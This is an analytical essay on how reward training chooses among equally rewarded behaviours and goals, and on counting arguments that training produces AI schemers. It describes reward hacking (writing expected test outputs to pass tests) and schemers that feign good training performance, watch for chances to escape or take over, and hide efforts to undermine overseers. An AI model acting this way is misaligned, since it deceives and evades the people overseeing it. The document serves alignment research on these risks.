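A policy trained by reward learns only from the situations its own actions lead to and the actions it tries there, whereas a classifier receives the same training images whatever it has learned so far. Most of the maze agents that Elliott and colleagues trained learned to head for the corner first, and during that stage they reached cheese elsewhere only when it was on their way. A policy's early habits therefore affect which rewards it receives, and those rewards shape its later habits.

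Language models trained by reward have the same limitation. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each question, scores them, and makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. An answer that never appears in a group receives no reward, however good it would have been. If a model finds a certain solution once in a thousand attempts and gets 128 attempts during training, that solution has only about a 12% chance of appearing.

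*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights that initially solved 0.1% of Countdown problems. If every problem were that hard for the model, only about 3% of groups of 30 answers would contain a correct one. GRPO with groups of that size raised the score to 0.5%. Evolution strategies, which test changes to the weights instead of relying on varied answers from one model, raised it to 14.4%.

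GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every answer is right, because no answer scores above the average. Once a policy always succeeds, the reward stops changing it, even if other policies would succeed equally often.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Reinforcement learning comes closest to random sampling when a penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the starting model produces a behaviour x, such as a complete answer, and let r(x) be the reward for x. Developers often train language models to maximise

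J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here E_π is the average over the behaviours that policy π produces, KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the same behaviours, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z, and substituting this into J gives

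J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when π and π* are identical and positive otherwise, so J is highest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for the whole sequence of states an agent passes through.

For two behaviours x₁ and x₂, the formula implies

π*(x₁)/π*(x₂) = π₀(x₁)/π₀(x₂) × exp((r(x₁) − r(x₂))/β).

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is one and the two behaviours keep their starting ratio. If the rewards differ, the effect depends on β. When β is 0.1, for example, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 148.

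Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with π₀ as the prior, the reward as evidence and π* as the posterior. If the reward is one for success and zero for failure, π* approaches π₀ restricted to successes as β shrinks towards zero. Sampling from that limit is equivalent to drawing answers from π₀ until one succeeds, which is like guess and check applied to answers instead of weights.

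But π* is a distribution over behaviours, whereas a goal volume is a probability of drawing certain weights. Suppose a coding model can pass a program's tests either by fixing the bug or by cheating, which here means writing the expected outputs into the program, and that it starts out fixing the bug ten times as often as it cheats. The best penalised policy is a single model that does both in that same ratio. Random draws of weights might instead give ten models that always fix the bug for every one that always cheats.

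The formula also compares only behaviours that differ during training. "Reach the coin" and "go right" lead to the same behaviour on CoinRun's training levels, so π* doesn't determine which is more likely. If someone moves the coin, the network's behaviour depends on how the changes to its weights during training affect levels it never trained on.

Training may also end somewhere other than π*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that developers often limit the divergence in other ways, such as by stopping training early, for which the exact result probably doesn't hold. A model may also be unable to represent π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests very simple language models that choose each token from the previous one alone. From all eight random starting models, training with a KL penalty made almost all outputs valid but removed nearly all their variety.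 Other models of the same type were much closer to the target distribution. The likely reason is that KL(π ‖ π*) heavily penalises producing outputs that π* almost never produces but hardly penalises omitting some that it does. A model that can't match π* can therefore do best by concentrating on a few of the outputs that π* produces.

### Two successful actions without a penalty

Without a penalty, achieving the highest possible reward doesn't determine how often a policy chooses each of several equally rewarded behaviours. That depends on how training reaches that reward, as a problem with three actions shows. Actions A and B earn a reward of 1, and C earns nothing. The policy starts by choosing A with probability 0.10, B with probability 0.01 and C with probability 0.89. If we sample from this policy and keep only the successes, 90.9% of them are A and 9.1% are B, so the ratio stays at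 10 to 1.

Now let training adjust the policy by gradient steps. A softmax policy gives each action a a score z_a and chooses it with probability

p_a = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b),

where the sum covers all the actions. If J is now just the expected reward, which here equals p_A + p_B, the gradient for each score is

∂J/∂z_a = p_a (r_a − J).

At the start, J is 0.11, so the gradient is 0.10 × 0.89 = 0.089 for A and 0.01 × 0.89 = 0.0089 for B. Both actions are equally good, but A's score rises ten times as fast because the policy chooses A ten times as often. This widens A's lead, which makes its score rise faster still relative to B's. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general rule for how the ratio of two actions changes:

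d/dt log(p_A/p_B) = p_A (r_A − J) − p_B (r_B − J).

With equal rewards of 1, the right-hand side is (p_A − p_B)(1 − J), which is positive as long as p_A is greater than p_B and the policy sometimes fails.

For very small steps, the ratio of A's probability to B's has an exact solution. The scores of A and B always rise in the proportion p_A to p_B, which keeps exp(−z_B) − exp(−z_A) constant. If each score starts as the logarithm of its action's probability, that constant is 100 − 10 = 90, and the ratio is always 1 + 90 exp(z_A). The sum of the three scores is also constant, which determines the score of C. The table shows how the policy changes as its expected reward rises.

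| Expected reward | Probability of A | Probability of B | Ratio of A to B | Probability of B at a constant ratio of 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 10.0% | 1.00% | 10 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 48.2% | 1.82% | 26 | 4.5% |
| 90% | 88.9% | 1.15% | 77 | 8.2% |
| 99% | 98.6% | 0.39% | 254 | 9.0% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.12% | 806 | 9.1% |

Although B succeeds every time, training makes it less likely. A KL penalty with β of about 0.15 would also give an expected reward of 99%, but the policy would choose B 9% of the time.

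How fast the ratio grows depends on the starting gap. If A and B start at 5.2% and 4.8%, the ratio is only about 2 to 1 when the expected reward reaches 99%. If they start equal, the exact gradient keeps them equal. But a real training run estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts, so an action that comes up more often early on by chance can take the lead.

Sinha and colleagues argue that maximising expected reward causes this collapse whatever the algorithm. This is too broad, because the factor p_a in the gradient comes from taking ordinary gradient steps in the scores. The natural gradient method changes each score in proportion to r_a − J, without that factor. The scores of A and B would then increase by the same amount, and the ratio of their probabilities would stay at 10 to 1.

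A three-action problem is also far simpler than a language model, which uses the same weights for all its answers. Reinforcing one answer can make a similar one more likely, even if the model never produces that one during training. So the 254-to-1 figure is not a prediction about any real model.

### Loss of variety in language models

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, looked for the same effect using problems with several correct solutions. In one kind, the model has to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour. An automatic checker determines whether an answer is right and which solution it gives. They measure variety as the probability that two correct answers to the same problem give different solutions,

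1 − Σ q_c²,

where q_c is the share of correct answers that give solution c. In the three-action problem, this measure would fall from 0.165 at the start to 0.008 when the expected reward reaches 99%.

Researchers trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on five kinds of problem, using three reinforcement learning methods and five seeds for each combination. The average variety of its solutions fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and problem. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 programming test problems in more than one way. After training with a variant of GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

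The researchers then tried to break the link between how often a solution appears and how strongly training reinforces it. They stored one example of each correct solution the model found and, in addition to the usual updates, trained on the stored examples equally. Averaged over the five kinds of problem, variety ended at 0.372, compared with 0.004 without the stored examples, and the model solved more problems. This only partly supports the explanation from the three-action problem, because variety still reached 0.218 when they stored just the first solution found for each problem, which gave the model no balanced practice on different solutions.

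They also tested KL penalties of different strengths. With a stronger penalty, the model kept more variety but usually solved fewer problems. The formula for π* predicts this trade-off, because a large β leaves more probability on the starting model's failures as well as on its rarer successes.

Leading models also show little variety on these problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 1,024 correct answers to 128 of the colouring problems, and 95.1% of the pairs of answers to the same problem used the same colouring. There is no measurement from before the model's reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much of this similarity came from that stage. d'Aliberti and colleagues also found that different models tend to give different solutions, so combining two models' answers covers more solutions.

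Training often considerably changes the odds of colourings that earn equal reward, although colourings are behaviours rather than goals. The odds of two equally rewarded policies may therefore change during training unless a penalty or some other part of the method keeps them fixed.

### Distance from the starting model

Reinforcement learning can leave a model closer to its starting point than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate examples from elsewhere, such as answers written by another model. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, is *on-policy*, meaning it trains the model on answers the model has just produced.

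*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, chemistry questions, software tool use and a simulated robot task, using many training settings and no KL penalty. At similar scores on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability. KL(π₀ ‖ π), the trained model's divergence from the starting model on the new task, was a good predictor of how much a model forgot. It explained 96% of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models.

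*RL's Razor* (2025) compared four training methods on a chemistry task to find out why reinforcement learning stays closer to the starting model. Two methods trained on the model's own answers (on-policy data), and two trained on answers from elsewhere. In each pair, one method pushed the model away from wrong answers and the other only reinforced right ones. Both on-policy methods kept the model closer to its starting point, whether or not they used wrong answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also concludes that reinforcement learning forgets less mainly because it uses on-policy data, not because of a KL penalty.

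A supervised model can also forget less if its training targets are close to the starting model's distribution. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues found the labels that would solve the new task with the least divergence from the starting network. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training converges to the successful policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀). In the three-action problem, that policy keeps A and B at 10 to 1. The table shows a different result because it assumes many small gradient steps, whereas the proof assumes that each update moves the policy almost all the way to the distribution of current successes.

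The disagreement is also smaller when measured by KL divergence. A policy that always succeeds and keeps the 10 to 1 ratio has a divergence of 2.21 nats from the starting policy. One that always chooses A has a divergence of 2.30, and one that imitates a teacher who always chooses B has a divergence of 4.61. So gradient training ends up much closer to the starting policy than imitating that teacher would, even if it eliminates B. The average divergence can be small even when training has completely removed a rare behaviour.

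This suggests that the goals of a model trained on-policy depend heavily on the model it started from. The models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs also support this. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical to the starting model's representations, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the one trained by imitation scored 0.56. Neither measurement tests a goal directly. A model could stay close to its starting model on chemistry questions and encyclopedia text but act differently in the unusual situations that would reveal a difference in goals.

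### Evolution strategies and gradient methods

Like GRPO, evolution strategies use reward to improve a model, but they don't calculate a gradient. Comparing the two shows whether training methods that reach the same score also produce the same behaviour.

Qiu and colleagues made this comparison by training a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to the length of the shortest correct answer, so for "Name one primary color", any three random symbols would get the same reward as "Red". With no KL penalty or a weak one, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Evolution strategies never did so in these experiments, although they used no penalty and got similar rewards.

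Qiu and colleagues propose an explanation based on volume, which they present as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence. Evolution strategies maximise the average reward of a cloud of weight settings around the current model. A trick that works only at one precise setting scores badly on average because the settings near it earn little reward. Evolution strategies would therefore favour wide regions over narrow ones more than a method that improves a single setting does.

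In a later study, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO outperformed evolution strategies in seven of eight combinations of model and task, usually by three or four percentage points. Their GRPO run brought a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to 56.4% on Countdown, while Qiu and colleagues had reached only 14.8% using GRPO on the same model. A ranking of training methods therefore depends a lot on how well the researchers implement and tune each one. Abdi and colleagues also found that continued training with evolution strategies reduced the model's score on an unrelated test of common sense by about 10%, while GRPO left it stable.

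*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO by training a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn. The two methods reached similar accuracy on those tasks. On a test of general knowledge, the model trained by evolution strategies fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model rose to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, the evolution strategies model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

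The weights differed far more. Evolution strategies moved them about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did, in a nearly unrelated direction. Yet when Hoy and colleagues mixed the two sets of weights in various proportions, accuracy on the tasks stayed about as high. The two models apparently lie far apart in one connected region of good solutions.

Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk. Most directions in parameter space hardly affect the task, so in those directions the scores give evolution strategies almost no guidance and the random changes accumulate. If α is the size of each step, d the number of weights, T the number of steps and N the number of altered copies per step, the expected distance is about

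α √(dT/N).

With the experiment's settings (α = 0.00075, four billion weights, 100 steps and 30 copies), the formula predicts a distance of about 87 after the first task, and the measured distance was 87.28. After four tasks and 400 steps, it predicts twice that, about 173, and the measured distance was 173.00.

Evolution strategies spread out at random around the starting model in directions that don't affect the score. GRPO moves little overall, much as gradient descent left a − b unchanged in the two-weight model. If a learned goal depended on such directions, the two methods could produce different mixtures of goals at the same level of competence. None of these studies tested for that, but their results make it unsafe to assume that all training methods sample policies with the same odds.

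Repeated runs of the same method can also differ. In most fine-tuning experiments, every run starts from the same pretrained weights, and the seed affects things like which answers the model samples and which random changes it tries. Differences between runs therefore show how much chance during training matters. In one GRPO setting, Qiu and colleagues' four runs earned fairly similar rewards (mean 0.881, standard deviation 0.062) but ended at very different distances from the starting model (mean divergence 1.38, standard deviation 1.19). In Hoy and colleagues' four-task experiment, evolution strategies varied more than GRPO. They measured how much training on one task changed behaviour on the other three, as a fraction of the change on the trained task. Over three seeds, this fraction averaged 0.53 for evolution strategies (standard deviation 0.41) and 0.23 for GRPO (standard deviation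 0.11). Three or four runs are too few to estimate how often training produces a rare behaviour.

### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives a general account of how reward and starting point combine. It describes a network in terms of "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the network that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence to the extent that it causes behaviour that training reinforces. Its final influence also depends on an "implicit prior", which covers everything else that makes some patterns more likely than others, such as pretraining or a tendency towards simple solutions. In this model, a motivation is a pattern that favours actions predicted to lead to a certain result. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply that the network contains a separate part for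 wanting things.

To predict how strongly training selects a motivation, one draws a diagram of what causes what. Suppose a coding model earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing an automatic grader, and that higher reward gives the patterns behind it more influence over the finished model. Three kinds of motivation would then do as well as possible:

- Seeking reward, or something closely tied to being selected, such as influence over the finished model.
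- Seeking a later result of being selected, as a schemer does.
- A mixture of narrower motivations that together earn the maximum reward, for example one for passing tests and another for pleasing the grader.

The motivation the developers intended may earn less reward than all three. If some of the tests are wrong, a model whose goal is to write correct code will fail tests that a model whose goal is to pass them will pass.

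Several motivations can do equally well in training, so selection alone can't determine which one results. The outcome also depends on the prior. Mallen and Shlegeris also don't expect training to select the best-scoring motivation every time. They suggest that many current models never try some ways of cheating during training that would have earned more reward, and so stay closer to their pretrained behaviour.

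The combination of prior and selection has been compared to Bayesian updating. The comparison fits training with a KL penalty, where equally rewarded behaviours keep their starting odds. It fits the three-action problem less well, because there the starting odds affect every update, and a ratio of 10 to 1 grows to 254 to 1. Treating the result as a single update on the prior would greatly overestimate how often the policy chooses B, the less likely of the two equally rewarded actions.

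When several motivations favor the same action, a reward for that action can reinforce all of them at once. How much it reinforces each one depends on the network. On the straight track, for example, training left the balance between the two goals unchanged when the network had a bias, but could shift it when the network had no bias and positions ran from 0 to 1. In the behavioral selection model, these differences are part of the prior, but the model doesn't provide a way to calculate them.

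Mallen and Shlegeris add that developers also select among models, because they test a model before release and change its training if they dislike the results. A motivation that earns the most reward may therefore still be selected against if it shows up in those tests. Two motivations that produce identical behavior in training and in every test remain equally fit. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, notes that their account also omits the possibility that an AI's motivations change when it reflects on them. Two models with the same training record could then develop different motivations through later reasoning.

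## What the evidence does for counting arguments about misaligned goals

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* includes counting arguments in its implicit prior. These arguments favour scheming over seeking reward because many different long-term goals lead to scheming. How much such an argument establishes depends on what it counts and what it assumes about how training selects.

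### The strict and hazy arguments

A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still do well in training, while other models need fairly specific goals. Carlsmith bases two arguments on this difference.

The "strict counting argument" is that training will probably produce a schemer, other things equal, because possible schemers outnumber other possible models. This requires the strong premise that every model in the count earns the same reward and does equally well on anything else training favours, so that training is equally likely to select each of them. Carlsmith doubts this, since schemers and other models differ in ways that could matter to training. A similar argument would show that nobody can build a car, because most arrangements of car parts are not cars.

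Carlsmith finds the "hazy counting argument" more persuasive. There are many ways a model could be a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think that training avoids schemers. The argument requires only that the variety of suitable goals makes scheming more plausible and that we know of nothing in training that strongly disfavours it, not that training draws goals uniformly. A model could also do well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but nobody would give that much weight because it is a single odd goal. Carlsmith calls the hazy argument unprincipled and informal, and it doesn't produce a numerical estimate.

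Even an enormous number of misaligned goals may matter little if selection against them is strong. Carlsmith supposes that there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and that each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals. A hundred such steps would then cancel the ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. But the steps help only if something about schemers makes training select against them. If a schemer and the intended model earn exactly the same reward, that pressure has to come from something other than reward. *Summing up Scheming AIs section 5* lists selection pressures of this kind, which an argument based on high reward alone leaves out, as one of two sources of comfort.

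### The overfitting objection

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* applies the same reasoning to ordinary learning. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function. An overfitting network, which fits the training examples but fails on new ones, can fail in almost any way. By that reasoning, there are "more" overfitting networks, so training should produce one. Yet trained networks usually generalise, as the network that learned to add four-digit numbers did.

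Networks that fit their training data but generalise badly do exist. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who found networks that classified nearly all their training examples correctly but got less than 53% of new ones right, where guessing would get 50%. These networks were close in parameter space to the one that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% right. Belrose and Pope also point out that counting functions would lead us to expect larger networks to generalise worse, since they can represent more bad functions, but wider networks usually generalise better.

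They trace the error to the *principle of indifference*, the rule of giving every outcome the same probability when nothing favours any of them. The rule's answers depend on how one describes the outcomes. One of their examples is Bertrand's paradox, which is about the probability that a random chord of a circle, a straight line joining two points on it, is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

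In a forum discussion in May 2026, a critic of counting arguments about AI goals used the same paradox. A defender replied that goals compatible with human survival would make up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of goals. The critic called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and added that only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution readily produces legs.

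Bertrand's paradox disappears once someone specifies how to draw the random chord. For neural networks, the sampling distribution specifies how to draw the network, so each goal has a definite volume once we also fix the architecture and the tests for each goal. This answers the complaint that asking about these volumes is meaningless, but someone still has to measure them. It also leaves open whether training produces goals in proportion to their volumes.

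The objection to counting every policy equally applies to goals as well as to accuracy. In a later exchange under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one participant pointed to CoinRun agents that became much more likely to seek the coin once it appeared in random places in 2% of the levels. A vast number of strange policies would also fit those levels. If training were equally likely to produce any policy that fit, this small change to the data should almost never have led to coin-seeking.

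### Carlsmith's reply

Belrose and Pope apply their objection to the hazy argument too. There are lots of ways to overfit, so by the same reasoning overfitting deserved substantial weight. Carlsmith accepts this, but doesn't think giving it that weight was unreasonable before anyone had the evidence. In his example, Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems sensible to give substantial weight to the possibility that he ate Chinese food, even without assuming that he chose at random. We then learn that Bob played golf last week, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. The count would have misled us about his hobbies, but it isn't clear that we can infer much from this about his taste in food.

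Training avoids overfitting, but this is evidence against scheming only if the preference that disfavours overfitting also disfavours scheming. Carlsmith asks what that preference might be. If training favours models that behave the same way in training and afterwards, a schemer might qualify, since it pursues the same goal throughout. If training favours simplicity, the inference depends on whether schemers are simple. Carlsmith adds that good evidence about what training favours could easily outweigh any counting argument.

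The reply shows that one failed count doesn't discredit every other. But restaurants are unusually well suited to counting because they are separate businesses of broadly similar size, so a thousand of them probably serve more people than a hundred. Goals have no such natural size. Counting them is more like counting restaurants when some have one table and others have a billion, and the volumes of functions in small networks vary by far more than that.

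### Functions, programs and weight settings

Evan Hubinger, lead author of the paper that introduced the term "mesa-objective", replied that Belrose and Pope had attacked the wrong kind of counting argument. He argued that counting functions is never sound, and that a proper argument measures programs or weight settings. His example is a set of points on a straight line, where a learner could find the line or memorise each point. Many different programs draw the same line, because a short program can be padded with any amount of code that does nothing. A count of functions treats all these programs as one, so memorising seems to allow more possibilities because it leaves the values between the points free.

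Suppose, with invented numbers, that every program is a string of 100 bits and that drawing the line fixes 20 of them. The other 80 can take any values, so 2^80 programs draw the line. If each way of memorising the points fixes 90 bits, only 2^10 programs implement it. Even a billion ways of memorising would together have about 2^40 programs, roughly a trillionth as many as the line. Counting programs therefore predicts that the learner will generalise, so the overfitting objection doesn't refute an argument based on such a count.

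Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, agreed that it is better to measure weight settings but doubted that anyone had made the argument that way. In a talk, Hubinger had said that there is essentially one way for a model to share its designers' values exactly. That can't be true of weight settings, because swapping neurons gives many settings that behave identically. Turner concluded that the existing counting arguments provide practically no evidence that pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning will produce schemers. A repaired argument would have to estimate how much of parameter space leads to scheming, which is much harder than listing goals.

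Hubinger answered that the talk was informal and had never been about functions, but acknowledged that it is hard to connect a realistic measure over networks to a property such as deception. The argument has a sound form if it measures weight settings, but it loses its main attraction, which was that anyone could run it by thinking of examples of goals. "More weight settings lead to scheming than to the intended goal" is an empirical claim, and it could be false even if schemers have a trillion possible goals.

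### The number of goals and the cost of each

A simple calculation shows how the number of goals and their simplicity combine. Suppose that each alternative goal takes b more bits to specify than the intended one, and that each extra bit halves a goal's volume. N alternatives then have a combined volume of

N × 2^(−b)

times that of the intended goal. The table gives some examples.

| Alternative goals | Extra bits for each | Combined volume, relative to the intended goal | Intended goal's share of the total |
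|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 0.24 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.98 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 3.9 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 244 | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 24 | 0.06 | 94% |

In the first and third rows, alternatives outnumber the intended goal a thousand to one. A four-bit difference between the rows determines whether the intended goal has most of the volume or only a fifth. Doubling the number of alternatives has the same effect as reducing the number of bits each one requires by one.

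Splitting each of the thousand alternative goals into equal halves gives two thousand goals that each take 13 more bits than the intended goal instead of 12, but their combined volume is still 0.24 times the intended goal's. A long list of alternatives can also distract from one strong rival. If one of the thousand took two bits fewer than the intended goal, it alone would have four times the intended goal's volume and about 16 times that of the other alternatives combined. "Go right" might be such a rival in CoinRun.

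In the exchange under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. The specification "the goal is", with the rest left blank, is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". If random bits fill the blank, the short specification covers an enormous list of goals. One can explain its large volume either as the sum of many small volumes or as the result of one short description. The other participant asked what counting contributes once the goals have weights. It still contributes something, because N appears in the formula, but N has no meaning without b.

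Nobody has measured how many bits real goals require, and the rule that each bit halves the volume is an assumption about networks. Carlsmith gives a rough upper limit for one part of the total, the bits needed to point to a concept the model already has. If the model has 2^50 concepts that could become goals, a 50-bit label can tell them apart, so pointing to an average one need not take more than 50 bits. At one weight per bit, that is 50 weights in a model with a trillion, which Carlsmith regards as tiny.

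A 50-bit difference in complexity between two goals is tiny as a share of the model's capacity, so the simpler goal would free up very little capacity for earning more reward. But if each extra bit halves the volume of parameter space that implements a goal, 50 bits change that volume by a factor of about 10^15. The difference can therefore be negligible if simplicity matters only through reward, and decisive if training favors goals with more volume. Anyone who argues from simplicity has to state which of these they assume.

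### Abundant solutions and undetermined goals

Gan and Isola found many different improved models around a single pretrained one, but they recorded differences in the models' scores, not their goals. Their result therefore doesn't show that training fails to determine the goal. Tests such as the choice between a yellow gem and a green line do provide good evidence that equal reward can fail to determine a goal.

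A better argument from abundance is that when solutions are abundant, selecting random draws for performance can't make a rare goal much more common. If the draws are taken around a pretrained model, their goals therefore depend mostly on pretraining, but this doesn't show whether pretraining favours the intended goals.

An undetermined goal is still a reason for caution. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it. Belrose and Pope are less concerned. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at flies, but would snap at any small black dot, is aiming at flies or at dots. They deny that there is a precise inner goal to find, and think it is enough if a system behaves well in every situation it is likely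 to meet.

That is a reasonable answer for the frog, as long as most black dots are flies. It doesn't assure us about a CoinRun network after someone moves the coin, which is when the description matters. But to go from "the goal could be something else" to "the goal is probably something else", we need to know the proportions, and we can't infer them from the variety of solutions or the possibility of a different goal.

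### Simplicity bias and the intended goal

Simplicity bias explains why counts of functions wrongly predict overfitting, but it would favour the intended goal only if that goal were simpler for the network than its rivals. The correct rule in arithmetic is much simpler than a table of arbitrary answers, whereas in CoinRun "go right" may well be simpler than the intended goal.

Elliott and colleagues derived a condition under which an idealised Bayesian learner prefers a simpler policy to one that earns more reward. Let δλ be the difference between the two policies' local learning coefficients, δG the difference in their average reward, and n the number of recorded episodes. Ignoring smaller terms, the simpler policy wins if

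δλ > (n / log n) × δG.

In their experiment, the average coefficients for corner-seeking and cheese-seeking differed by about 203. With 100,000 episodes, an agent with that advantage in simplicity would win if its reward per episode were lower by less than about 0.023, where reaching the cheese in a single step earns 1. With a million episodes, the limit falls to about 0.003. More data therefore helps a policy only if it earns more reward than the alternative. If both earn the same reward, δG is zero and the simpler policy wins however large n is.

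The figure of 203 doesn't apply when the cheese is always in the corner, but agents trained that way learn to seek the corner. Elliott and colleagues suggest that something similar can happen with reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences between answers. A rule such as "longer answers are better" may fit the data nearly as well as a more complex account of quality, and the simplicity bias would then favour the simpler rule.

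Carlsmith gives another reason not to assume that simplicity bias works as well for goals as it does for facts. A preference for simple theories helps a network predict the world if the patterns in the world are simple, but the training data contains no "true goal" that a preference for simple goals would help it discover, unless some form of moral realism is true. Very strong selection for simplicity might produce a goal with no connection to training. For example, if "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a model trained to collect coins might end up with it. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions, partly because they ignore the path that training takes.

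The best case for the intended goal relies on concepts the model already has. A large language model has to represent honesty, helpfulness and reward to understand its training, whatever its goals are. To produce an honest goal, training then only has to turn an existing concept into a goal. Carlsmith thinks this may be hardly any harder for a complex concept than for a simple one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that developers may make it easier still by making the intended behaviour prominent in training. But training also makes reward prominent, so the same consideration favours at least one unintended goal.

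Which kind of simplicity a network prefers also matters. Belrose would be shocked if that preference had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Belrose and Pope point instead to evidence that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. They think this counts against schemers, which have to change their behaviour dramatically when subtle clues suggest that they could escape. Such a model may have a goal that is quite simple to describe even though its outputs are complicated. But its volume in weight space depends on how the weights produce those outputs, so it can't be inferred from the short description of the goal alone.

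### Random success as evidence about training

If random sampling can find good solutions, training may work in much the same way, and the volume of parameter space each goal occupies may predict which goals training produces. This inference assumes that sampling and training produce each goal at similar rates when the training data doesn't distinguish between the goals. Comparing their accuracy on ordinary data doesn't test this assumption.

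A defender can reply that volume doesn't have to be an accurate guide, as long as the training method's bias isn't strong enough to overturn the conclusion drawn from it. This is a good reply when the volumes are very unequal. In the three-action problem, training turned a ratio of 10 to 1 into 254 to 1, a change by a factor of 25, or nearly five bits. If training favoured each of the thousand 12-bit alternatives over the intended goal by that factor, their combined weight would rise from 0.24 to 6.2. If each alternative needed 30 extra bits, the same bias would leave their combined weight at about 0.00002.

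Researchers could measure both the goal volumes and the training bias for a small network on a task like CartPole, but they know neither for a language model. The factor of 25 comes from a toy problem, so it doesn't limit how large the bias could be in a language model.

### Scheming and its extra machinery

Schemers are a special case because almost any long-term goal could lead a schemer to do well in training. A CoinRun agent that wants to avoid the coin will score badly, but a capable planner that wants paperclips in ten years may collect every coin now. Byrnes therefore thinks CoinRun provides little evidence about schemers, since its agents are far too simple to scheme. Byrnes also agrees that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if there are other reasons to think scheming isn't a realistic possibility.

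Many different goals could lead a model to scheme, but Carlsmith describes extra reasoning that a schemer has to do. It has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal, and it has to keep checking whether it could escape or take over without getting caught. It may also try to undermine its overseers, which it would then have to hide.

In the bit calculation, this machinery adds the same number of bits to every schemer. If a thousand long-term goals together have 3.9 times the intended goal's volume before those bits are included, two bits of machinery reduce that to 0.98 times and five bits to 0.12 times. Adding more long-term goals raises the total again. The total therefore depends on both the number of goals and the bits of machinery, and a count of goals leaves out the machinery.

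Byrnes replies that the machinery may not be extra. Random networks can't plan over long periods or deceive anyone, so a count is evidence against their having those abilities. But a powerful system that already plans well has acquired the ability to plan through training. Much of the machinery is therefore not extra, though perhaps some still is, because a deceptive model has to apply its planning to its own training, and an equally capable model whose goal is just to do the task doesn't.

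Carlsmith tried to compare the computing resources that scheming would use with those that a simpler goal would save. Suppose a model performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and deciding to do well in training takes ten of them. Scheming then uses at least 0.1% of the steps. Suppose also that a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million weights on average, so a much simpler goal would save at most about 0.0001% of the model's weights.

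On these figures, the extra reasoning seems to outweigh the saving from the simpler goal, as Carlsmith guesses. But the two percentages measure different resources, and a model that stored its decision wouldn't need to make it again for every input. Carlsmith also thinks that both effects could be smaller than the noise in a training process that doesn't optimise very hard. Neither percentage measures volume, and the effect of ten steps of reasoning on volume would depend heavily on whether they need only a few particular weights or a great many.

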